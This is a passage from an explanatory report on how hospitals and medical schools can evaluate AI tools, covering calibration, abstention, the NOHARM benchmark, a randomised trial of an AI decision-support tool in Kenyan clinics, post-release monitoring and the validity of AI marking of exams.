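Groups in which errors are likely to be more common or more harmful need separate testing. For an antibiotic tool, these would include children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease. For a marking tool, they would include candidates who write in a second language, whose phrasing may lose them marks even when their reasoning is sound. Scripts near the pass mark also need separate testing, because an error of one mark can change the result.

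No institution can test every group. Dividing patients by age, sex, kidney function and ethnicity soon leaves only a handful of cases in each category, and the results for some categories will look bad by chance. It is more practical to choose a few groups beforehand, on clinical or educational grounds, and make sure the test includes enough people from each.

### Stability when the wording changes

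A recommendation should not depend on whether the doctor types "allergic to penicillin" at the start of her question or at the end, and a student should not lose a mark for writing "ECG" instead of "electrocardiogram". If outputs change with such details, the system's test score holds only for the wording used in the test.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, came close to testing this by adding notes of increasing caution to 500 medical exam questions, such as a warning that some details might be incomplete. The accuracy of GPT-5, the newest of their five models, stayed between 82% and 84%. This is encouraging, but adding a note is a smaller change than rewording the case, and many individual answers can change while average accuracy stays steady. If a new wording turned 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, accuracy would be the same,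 although 80 patients would have received different advice. A proper test would compare the answers to both wordings of each case.

*The Checking Problem* suggests running the same input three times. If the answers differ, the doctor has good reason to distrust them. It also takes little effort to confirm that any passages the tool cites exist. A recommendation can also be too stable. It should change when a tester adds or deletes a penicillin allergy that matters to the treatment.

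### Calibration

A doctor wants to know how likely the recommendation in front of her is to be wrong, and she can't learn that from the tool's average error rate. Some tools attach a confidence level to each answer. This helps only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations, 100 with a confidence of 90% and 100 with a confidence of 60%. Doctors later establish that 80 of the first hundred and 60 of the second hundred were right. The tool's confidence was 10 percentage points too high in the first group and matched its accuracy in the second. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of recommendations in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

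Good calibration would let doctors concentrate on the doubtful cases. If their checks catch 65% of errors and overturn 2% of correct outputs, both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and checking takes almost no effort, they should check any answer whose confidence is below about 97%. An overconfident tool would lead them to skip answers they ought to check. But calibration alone is not enough, because a tool that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 75% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help doctors decide which answers to check.

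Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. On the unaltered questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. The older GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, with a confidence of 91%. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, was right on only half the questions, with a confidence of 99%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a stated confidence means the same thing in two products.

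The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o did best, at 38%. So a model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions but much too confident on unusual ones. The test is somewhat unfair, though, because the patient's details were all still there, and a student who noticed that the right answer was missing might also choose the nearest alternative.

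### Abstention

A tool abstains when it withholds an answer and leaves the case to a person. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* by deleting details essential to answering the question. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain. Adding an explicit option to abstain made them more cautious, and had a much larger effect than deleting the details. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. This suggests that makers should build the option into the product and not rely on the model to abstain without one. The option's larger effect is also a little worrying, because missing information ought to matter more to the answer than the layout of the question.

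Another approach is to test an answer before showing it. When all eight answers to a question agreed, Wang and colleagues compared the reasons given for them, then searched for evidence against the shared answer and asked the model again. Across their test sets, the model changed 14–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its correct ones. The system used both the comparison of reasons and the model's response to the new evidence to decide when to abstain, with a threshold designed to keep errors below 15% of the answers it gave. It answered 55% of these questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. The statistical guarantee applies only if future questions resemble those used to set the threshold. An error rate of 9% would also still be far too high for many prescriptions.

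A tool can avoid errors by declining cases, so its makers should report the share of cases it answers alongside its accuracy on them. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a tool for virtual urgent care that made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, even though the study had selected simple complaints. If a tool declines the right cases, doctors will be left with the hardest ones, and the hospital needs to give them enough time for these cases.

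### What to compare the tool with

The checking rule applies once somebody has decided to use a tool. That decision depends on the alternative, and clinicians disagree about the proper comparison. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists. For software that supports their own diagnoses, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, but 38% wanted this of software that non-specialists would use to screen for melanoma. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) gave random samples of doctors and the public in Sweden three scenarios and told them how well humans currently perform in each. Both groups demanded that AI do better. Fewer than half of the people approached replied in either survey, so enthusiasts or sceptics may be over-represented.

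The existing staff may also fail to meet such demands. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked 44 members of a Danish radiology department what error rate was acceptable in reading X-rays for knee arthritis. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. In earlier testing, the department's software had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10–14% of the time.

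Most patients do not see the best specialist, so rejecting a tool that is better than nine doctors in ten because it falls short of the best would leave most of them with worse care. There are still reasons to compare a tool with the best professional. A patient who would otherwise see an excellent specialist loses out if an average tool replaces that specialist, and one tool can repeat its mistakes across a whole country.

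The average professional is a more realistic standard, but it can mislead because a tool that meets it may be better or worse than the person it replaces. For example, a tool that diagnoses rashes correctly 85% of the time might match the average doctor, while the local specialist is right 92% of the time and the local GP 78%. The tool would harm patients if it replaced the specialist and help them if it replaced the GP.

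This is why the best comparison is usually with the care that patients would otherwise get. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* adds that even modestly accurate software can be valuable if it eases workloads or gives more people access to care. For somebody who would wait a year for a dermatologist, the alternative to the tool is a year without a diagnosis. The comparison should also cover what happens to patients, not only how well the tool performs a task. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

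This standard is weak because institutions partly control the alternative. A hospital that stops hiring radiologists can soon show that mediocre software is better than nothing. The physician Robert Wachter expects care from AI alone to become medicine's "economy class", and a low standard for poorly served patients could help make that permanent. A fair comparison would include the care the hospital could reasonably provide, for example by hiring another radiologist with the money it plans to spend on the software.

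In education, the alternative to using a model depends on the task. A student who writes a practice answer about chest pain may otherwise get no comments on it until after the exam, so imperfect feedback can be worth having. In the final exam, the alternative is a trained examiner, with a senior colleague checking a sample of the marks. A model that is good enough for the practice answer may not be good enough to replace that examiner.

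## What evidence supports acting on an AI's clinical recommendations?

A hospital deciding whether its doctors should act on an AI tool's recommendations can look at exam scores, tests on realistic cases, trials in working clinics and records kept after release. Exam scores are plentiful but are the weakest guide to what will happen to patients. Trials are a much better guide, but few exist, and the maker has often replaced the model by the time results come out.

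### Exam questions

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers doctors' clinical questions, got the first perfect score on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. A low score on an exam like this is a good reason to reject a model, but a high score is now a weak reason to choose one, since other leading models also do very well. Exams also leave out much of a doctor's work, because the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and listed the possible answers. For example, a question that asks a model to choose from five antibiotics doesn't test whether it would lower the dose for a patient with poor kidney function.

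A model can solve a hard diagnostic puzzle from a medical journal and still give poor advice. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, argue that a useful second opinion also needs accurate facts, coherent reasoning and a safe plan. They had eight models write reports on a set of published cases, first in free form and then with a fixed clinical structure. The structured reports scored higher for seven of the eight models, most clearly in the plan for managing the patient. The structure did not add to the models' medical knowledge, so a test of knowledge would have missed the improvement.

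### Real questions from doctors to specialists

The fullest test on realistic cases is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised July 2026). Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies without seeing the patient. Physicians chose 100 of these consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to prevent patients from being identified. Specialists then picked ten variations of each case that should not change the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. With the originals, this makes 1,100 tasks.

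The researchers scored the answers against a list of sensible and foolish actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models proposed actions, and physicians checked the proposals and merged them into a list of 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action on a nine-point scale, giving 12,747 ratings. An action rated 7 or more belongs in the plan, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

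In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5's plan cancelled the next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan was to give her drugs to dampen the reaction, then give the next dose as a slower infusion. The researchers present Gemini's plan as the weaker one.

They ran 45 language models but concentrated on 20 of them and on four clinical tools. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026), as well as medical models such as Google's MedGemma. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) lists the four tools as OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and the company's own LiSA. These tools use retrieval, meaning they search medical articles and guidelines and build their answers from what they find.

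Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

Doing nothing can cause harm only by omission, so the 37% is the share of cases that contained an action all three physicians considered severely harmful to leave out. If all the best system's severe errors fell in those cases, it made severe errors in about 8% of them. For the worst system, the share was probably between half and two-thirds.

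These percentages don't measure how many patients would be injured. The grading was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions were of counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add unprompted. The cases were also puzzling enough that a doctor had consulted a specialist, though most were not emergencies. A hospital should therefore expect plans that look complete to lack something important fairly often, but it should not expect a poor model to harm one patient in four.

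The main score counts a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24. Suppose a patient needs one action that would be severe to omit, two that would be moderate and four that would be mild, for a total weight of 44. A plan that omits only the four mild actions covers 40/44, or 91%, of what the patient needs. A plan that omits only the severe one covers 20/44, or 45%, although it includes six of the seven actions rather than three. The final score combines this coverage with the share of the plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, also weighted by severity.

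### Which product is safest?

Two companies have advertised their products as the leader on NOHARM. Mullie (2026) made the claim for Doximity in mid-July, in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. Two weeks later, AMBOSS claimed first place for LiSA, with a score of 86.15% and the 2.9% rate of severe errors. OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score, saying that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four tools, so a hospital can't use these results to choose between them.

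Wu and colleagues found that the clinical tools outperformed the best general models. Researchers at NYU Langone Health had reported the opposite a month earlier, as Palmer (2026) describes in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* In their three sets of clinical questions, tools including OpenEvidence did worse than general models. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of wanting to build a competing product, but they stood by their results. According to JMIR, the NYU researchers first submitted their study in December 2025, about half a year before Wu and colleagues ran their automated tests. Differences in the questions and in the versions tested could therefore both explain the conflict. The conclusion that clinical AI is safer than general AI is too broad to rely on.

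A model's instructions also affect its results. A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models' scores in NOHARM but lowered those of the clinical tools, probably because the tools' makers had already tuned their own instructions. In a study led by Mount Sinai, a brief safety reminder cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). This study also measured choices in prepared cases, not harm to patients. But a reminder takes almost no effort to add, and a hospital that reads a published score needs to know whether its own product includes one.

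NOHARM also tests the stability that a hospital would want. Every model scored worse on variations that should have made no difference, although the clinical tools' scores fell less. Where both manual and automated results were available, the products scored lower when testers typed in cases by hand, as a doctor would. The two rounds were run at slightly different times, so updates may explain part of the gap.

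### Doctors who left out good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

The physicians' plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but physicians with AI still scored below many models working alone. Physicians who actually used AI outscored those who didn't by a wider margin. This comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use AI, and may have chosen differently for easy and hard cases.

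The chat records show that GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. If physicians had added all its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, because physicians and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes.

The scoring may favour the models somewhat. Language models proposed the actions on the lists, and a physician may not write down advice that she would give in person, even though the instructions asked for a comprehensive plan. But this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, since access to AI improved physicians' scores on the same lists.

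A second model can also fill gaps in a plan. Plans improved when models from different companies reviewed each other's work and a strong model did the final review, but a weak final reviewer could make a good plan worse.

### Models from the second half of 2026

NOHARM's automated tests ended in June 2026, so its main results don't include the models released that autumn. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* covers several of them. It tests whether models can identify which of 900 simulated patients have a serious condition without sending everyone for urgent care. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 73.5 out of 100, but the test could not distinguish it from Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

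All 20 models missed some serious cases. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 of 640 and GPT-6 Astra missed 14, about 2% each. But Cortico reports that GPT-6 Astra missed 11 of the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. If those 11 are among the 14, it missed only 3 of the other 615 serious cases. A hospital that knew only the overall miss rate would not know that the model missed nearly half of the patients with one of the deadliest cancers.

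The patients come from a public dataset, which developers may have used to train their models. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* also acknowledges that AI models, including some of those tested, helped determine how serious each condition was. The ranking is therefore less informative than the pancreatic cancer result, which points to a specific weakness that other researchers can check.

### When a language model does the grading

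Medical AI tests of this kind produce far more text than specialists have time to read. In one small study, four models' answers to 40 cases came to an estimated 1,600–2,000 pages. Many researchers therefore use another language model to grade the answers, and the results can depend heavily on which model does the grading.

*Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o grade the same answers against the same six criteria. Their agreement was 0.153 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers got 89% from Claude and 57% from GPT-4o. Gemini had mixed up the cases 15 times, and Claude gave it partial credit for good reasoning about the wrong patient, while GPT-4o gave it almost nothing. Neither grader favoured its own answers. The study had no human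 graders, so it can't establish which model graded more accurately overall, but GPT-4o's low scores for the mix-ups seem more appropriate because a doctor can't use advice about the wrong patient.

NOHARM's grader has an easier task because specialists have already decided which actions are right, and it only has to find them in the plan. NOHARM compared the grader's decisions with 1,410 made by physicians, using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.784 between one physician and another. This is good evidence that the grader finds these actions in a plan about as well as a physician does.

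It is not evidence that the lists are complete. If all eight language models overlooked an action and the reviewing physicians didn't notice, no system would lose marks for omitting it. The test could therefore miss omissions that models have in common.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Researchers have to follow patients to find out whether they do better when clinicians use AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that did this at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checked the record as the officer typed and showed a green light for no concerns,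 yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The officer could ignore its advice.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347. Researchers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

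The raw figures lean slightly against the tool and the adjusted figure leans in its favour, most likely because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. At one, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, whatever the officers do, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

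| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is still too uncertain to show that the tool helped.

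The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, and officers in the same clinic could discuss cases. Both would tend to hide a benefit.

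Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. This suggests that the tool does not commonly cause serious harm, but by the rule of three, the rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600 patients. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths could require more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

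### Better notes and ignored alerts

The tool had a clearer effect on the officers' notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher with AI for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. Some of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record.

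The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It rated the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, about 4%, and was neutral about the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Even if every officer who followed the advice fully was wrong to do so, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved ignoring some or all of it. Most of that advice was sound. Unlike the panel, the officers had seen the patients, so they may sometimes have had good reasons that they didn't record, but this is unlikely to explain most of the cases. In some trials, researchers plant errors in AI advice to test for the opposite danger, that people will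 follow advice they should reject.

The review of red alerts can't show how often the tool gave a green light to something dangerous. Those errors matter at least as much, because an officer who sees a green light has less reason to look again.

### Fewer errors but no better recovery

An earlier study of the same tool seems much more positive. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of these visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers all worked for Penda, OpenAI or the local county government, so most had an interest in the tool's success.

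But despite their differing headlines, both studies found improvements in what clinicians wrote down, and neither found a significant difference in patient outcomes. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better.

Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet nearly all the patients recovered, so most of these errors can't have led to treatment failure within a couple of weeks. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

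The tool prevented a treatment error in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. If, say, one such error in 50 leads to treatment failure within two weeks, preventing those 72 would avert one or two failures. About 20 of every 1,000 patients in the later trial had treatment failures, so a difference of one or two would be almost impossible to detect.

Some benefits could also take longer than 14 days to appear, since conditions such as untreated high blood pressure may do no obvious harm for years. But officers with the tool did not diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often, so the trial gives little reason to expect a delayed benefit from treating it. A reduction in errors is a good reason to keep studying a tool, and may be reason enough for some hospitals to use one, but it does not by itself show that patients do better.

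The earlier results could have looked even better with AI grading. Physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer. GPT-4.1 and the tool's model are both from OpenAI and may reflect similar standards of good care.

### Monitoring after release

A trial lasts only a few months, so a hospital has to keep collecting evidence after it ends. For each output, the hospital should record the model's version, the instructions it was given and the documents it searched. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors came from a change to the tool or a change in the patients. The hospital also needs to know who saw the output and what they did with it, and the Kenyan configuration error showed that even the list of people with access can be wrong.

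Some simple measures are hard to interpret. In the earlier Kenyan study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues took this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to type to keep the alert from appearing. To distinguish these explanations, reviewers would have to compare the notes with the patients' outcomes.

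Reviewers should also check visits with no alert, but a small random sample will not find rare errors quickly. Suppose a hospital uses a tool 50 times a day, and an update raises the rate of severe errors from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Reviewers who check 5% of the outputs will come across a severe error about once every 133 days. The hospital will find problems sooner if it also looks where errors are likely to show up, such as prescriptions that pharmacists correct, patients who return unexpectedly and allergic reactions on the ward. It should track these separately for groups at higher risk.

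A new model restarts the count of error-free cases and can also change how a tool behaves in use. Penda designed AI Consult to run on any general model, which makes upgrading easy. But Penda's staff had spent months adjusting the instructions so that red alerts appeared for serious problems and not for every gap in the notes. A new model might follow the same instructions differently and produce twice as many alerts, which clinicians would soon start to ignore. NOHARM's results with different prompts suggest that changing the instructions can have similar effects. Updates can also arrive with little warning. During NOHARM's manual tests, one company said that its product was being updated and asked the researchers to repeat the test.

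Hospitals cannot run a new randomised trial for every update, but they can keep a private set of cases, including every serious error found so far, and run each new version on them before doctors see it. They can then run the new version in the background for a few weeks and have specialists review the cases where its recommendations differ from the old version's. Evidence about how clinicians use the tool, such as how often they ignore red alerts, may remain useful if an update leaves the screen and the number of alerts much the same, but evidence that the old model's advice was safe does not apply to the new model in the same way.

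## What evidence supports using an AI's judgement of a trainee?

Marks have no equivalent of a clinical trial, so a medical school that wants to rely on a model's marks has to justify this with several kinds of indirect evidence.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting and using a score in the intended way. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) treat validity as a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine but never prove. They warn that calling an assessment "validated" means only that somebody has collected evidence about it, and that evidence may have been weak or unfavourable.

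They compare assessments with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend PSA for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and finds cancers that don't need treatment. But it is still useful for monitoring men who already have the disease. Similarly, a model's mark may be good enough to guide a student's revision but not to justify failing her.

### From a page of writing to a decision

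The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the argument for an assessment into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a model gives a student's page on chest pain 12 out of 20, and the pass mark is 13.

Scoring is the step from a student's written answer to a mark. The school needs evidence that a mark of 12 reflects the quality of the answer, for example from comparing the model's marks with those of trained examiners. If students write by hand, the school also has to test the software that turns handwriting into text. Williamson points out that newer software can "correct" apparent errors. If a student writes a dangerous dose and the software transcribes the usual one, the mistake never reaches the marking model. The school also needs evidence that the few lines of comment are accurate, since *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications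 of feedback* includes the accuracy of feedback in this step.

Generalisation is the step from a student's answers on one exam to how they would do on all the cases the exam could have set. A student who saw a heart attack on the ward last week may do well on chest pain and badly on headache. Setting more cases can solve this problem, which even perfect marking can't. AI may help most here, because a school that can afford examiners for only three written cases might be able to set twelve if a model did much of the marking.

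Extrapolation is the inference from a student's performance in an exam to their performance on the ward. A student who writes an excellent plan may still fail to notice that a patient is getting worse. To test this inference, researchers compare students' exam marks with independent ratings of how they deal with real patients or actors playing patients.

At the decision step, the school has to justify failing the student, even if the mark is right and she is weak. It has to defend 13 as the pass mark and show that making students repeat the exam does some good. It also has to consider how the marking changes what students learn. If students hear that long lists of investigations earn higher marks, they will write long lists, and some may go on to order unnecessary tests for their patients.

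The argument fails if any of these steps fails. Cook and Hatala therefore advise schools to list their assumptions first and test the most doubtful ones. They note that researchers often neglect to do this. In AI marking, researchers most often test the assumption that the model agrees with human markers.

### The right mark for the wrong reason

A model can agree with examiners without assessing what they assess. If better students tend to write more, a model that mostly counts words will agree with examiners fairly well, but it will underrate a student who writes a short, perfect answer. Williamson notes that designers sometimes have to choose whether to include length, which can bring the model's marks closer to the examiners' even though it is irrelevant to the ability the exam is meant to measure. When a neural network learns its own features, someone has to investigate to find out whether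 it relies on length.

Agreement with examiners can also mean that a model has copied their bias. If examiners mark down clumsy English in a clinically sound answer, a model trained on their marks will learn to do the same, and this will raise its agreement with them.

Students can exploit irrelevant features once they know about them. A critic of automated marking used a program to generate 19 pairs of nonsense essays from a few keywords and submitted them to a practice service for a US graduate entrance test. The essays scored between 4 and 6 out of 6. The service used an older kind of software, and a modern language model would probably reject such essays, but students may find other ways to get marks they don't deserve. High agreement on past scripts doesn't protect against this, because the students who wrote them weren't trying to exploit a model's weaknesses.

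Williamson lists four claims a maker could make for its software: that it predicts examiners' marks, replicates the way they mark, complements them, or improves on them. Agreement with examiners by itself supports only the first claim. A maker that advertises its model as fairer than examiners can't prove this by showing close agreement, because the model can be fairer only where its marks differ from theirs.

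The quality of the human marks also limits what a model's agreement with them can show. If two examiners often disagree about how to mark an answer, the model matching one of them is weak evidence that its mark is right.

A more direct test is to alter answers and check how the marks change. Adding true but useless sentences to the page on chest pain shouldn't raise its mark, and deleting the electrocardiogram should lower it. Rewriting the page in the English of a second-language student, with the same clinical content, shouldn't change the mark. The results are better evidence than the model's own explanation of its mark.

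### How testers measure agreement

Testers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. This compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that would arise if each handed out the same collection of marks at random. The formula is:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ·Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ·Eᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that got mark i from the examiner and mark j from the model, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

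Suppose an examiner and a model each mark 100 short answers out of 2:

| | Model gives 0 | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner gives 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Examiner gives 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Examiner gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The examiner and the model differ by one mark on 20 answers, so the top of the fraction is 20 × 1 = 20. For the bottom, the examiner marked 20 answers as 0 and the model marked 30 answers as 2, so chance would produce 20 × 30 / 100 = 6 answers with that combination, each with a weight of 4. Adding up all the combinations in this way gives 98. Kappa is 1 − 20/98, or about 0.80.

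Kappa depends on the students as well as the markers. Suppose that two markers each give 90 of 100 answers a mark of 1, five a mark of 0 and five a mark of 2. They could agree on 80 answers and have a kappa of about 0, because two people handing out those marks at random would agree about as often. A low kappa in a class of very similar students may therefore be weak evidence about the model's marking.

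The best-known guidelines come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published in 2012. (This is David Williamson of the US testing organisation ETS, not Joanna Williamson, who wrote Ofqual's paper.) Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the thresholds that testing programmes commonly take from them:

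| Measure | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa or correlation between model and examiner | At least 0.70 | The model above, at 0.80, passes |
| Loss of agreement compared with two examiners | Less than 0.10 | If two examiners reach 0.85, the model must exceed 0.75 |
| Difference in mean marks, divided by the standard deviation | Less than 0.15 | If marks have a standard deviation of 3, the means must differ by less than 0.45 |

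The first threshold is fairly lenient. A correlation of 0.70 means that the model accounts for about half of the variation in examiners' marks (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest is error. The second can be even more lenient if the examiners are inconsistent. If two examiners reach only 0.60, a model that reaches 0.55 is only slightly worse, although neither the examiners' marks nor the model's would be a good basis for failing anyone. It makes sense to require a model to meet both thresholds.

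Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote their guidelines for software that complements human markers in high-stakes tests. Meeting them would not be enough to qualify a model as the sole marker, because that role needs much stronger evidence that the model relies on relevant features. In later guidance, ETS declines to set a single threshold for all tests.

Casabianca and colleagues found a test question on which the software was excellent by the usual standards, with a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised difference in means of only 0.01. They also compared its marks with the "true" mark, which is the average an answer would get from very many examiners. The software's squared error was only 25% smaller than if it had given every student the same average mark.

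### Good averages and unfair results

Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam marked out of 20, and 100 of them write in a second language. Examiners' marks have the same average and a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. The model is right on average for the 900, but it gives the other 100 students 1.5 marks too few. Its marks also scatter around the examiners' marks with a standard deviation of 1.5.

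Across all 1,000 students, the means differ by 0.15 marks, or 0.05 standard deviations, a third of the general limit. Kappa is 0.88, and would have been 0.89 without the bias. For the 100 students, however, the difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the general limit. To catch such differences, Williamson, Xi and Breyer's framework requires testers to repeat most of the checks for each relevant group.

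People may also object more to this kind of error than to inconsistent marking. Paul Newton, an assessment researcher cited by Williamson, observes that parents and students tolerate random errors better than bias, because exams exist partly to stop favouritism from deciding who advances. A model that is more accurate on average than examiners could therefore be less acceptable if its errors always affect the same students.

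A model can also agree closely with examiners overall but make many wrong decisions near the pass mark. Suppose another model gives the examiners' mark for half of the answers, one mark too many for a quarter and one too few for a quarter. Its kappa is about 0.97. If the pass mark is 13, and 100 students should get 12 and another 100 should get 13, then 25 of the first group will wrongly pass and 25 of the second will wrongly fail. Two examiners might disagree about who passes at least as often, so a school should measure how often they do and compare the model with that.

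### Four kinds of marking system

The evidence a school needs also depends on how its marking software works. Williamson's January 2026 paper for Ofqual compared four kinds. In the oldest, designers choose measurable features of an answer, such as its vocabulary, and fit a formula that predicts examiners' marks from them. The second kind is a neural network that learns its own features from marked answers. The third is a language model trained further on marked answers (fine-tuning). The fourth is a general language model that is given only the mark scheme and the student's answer.

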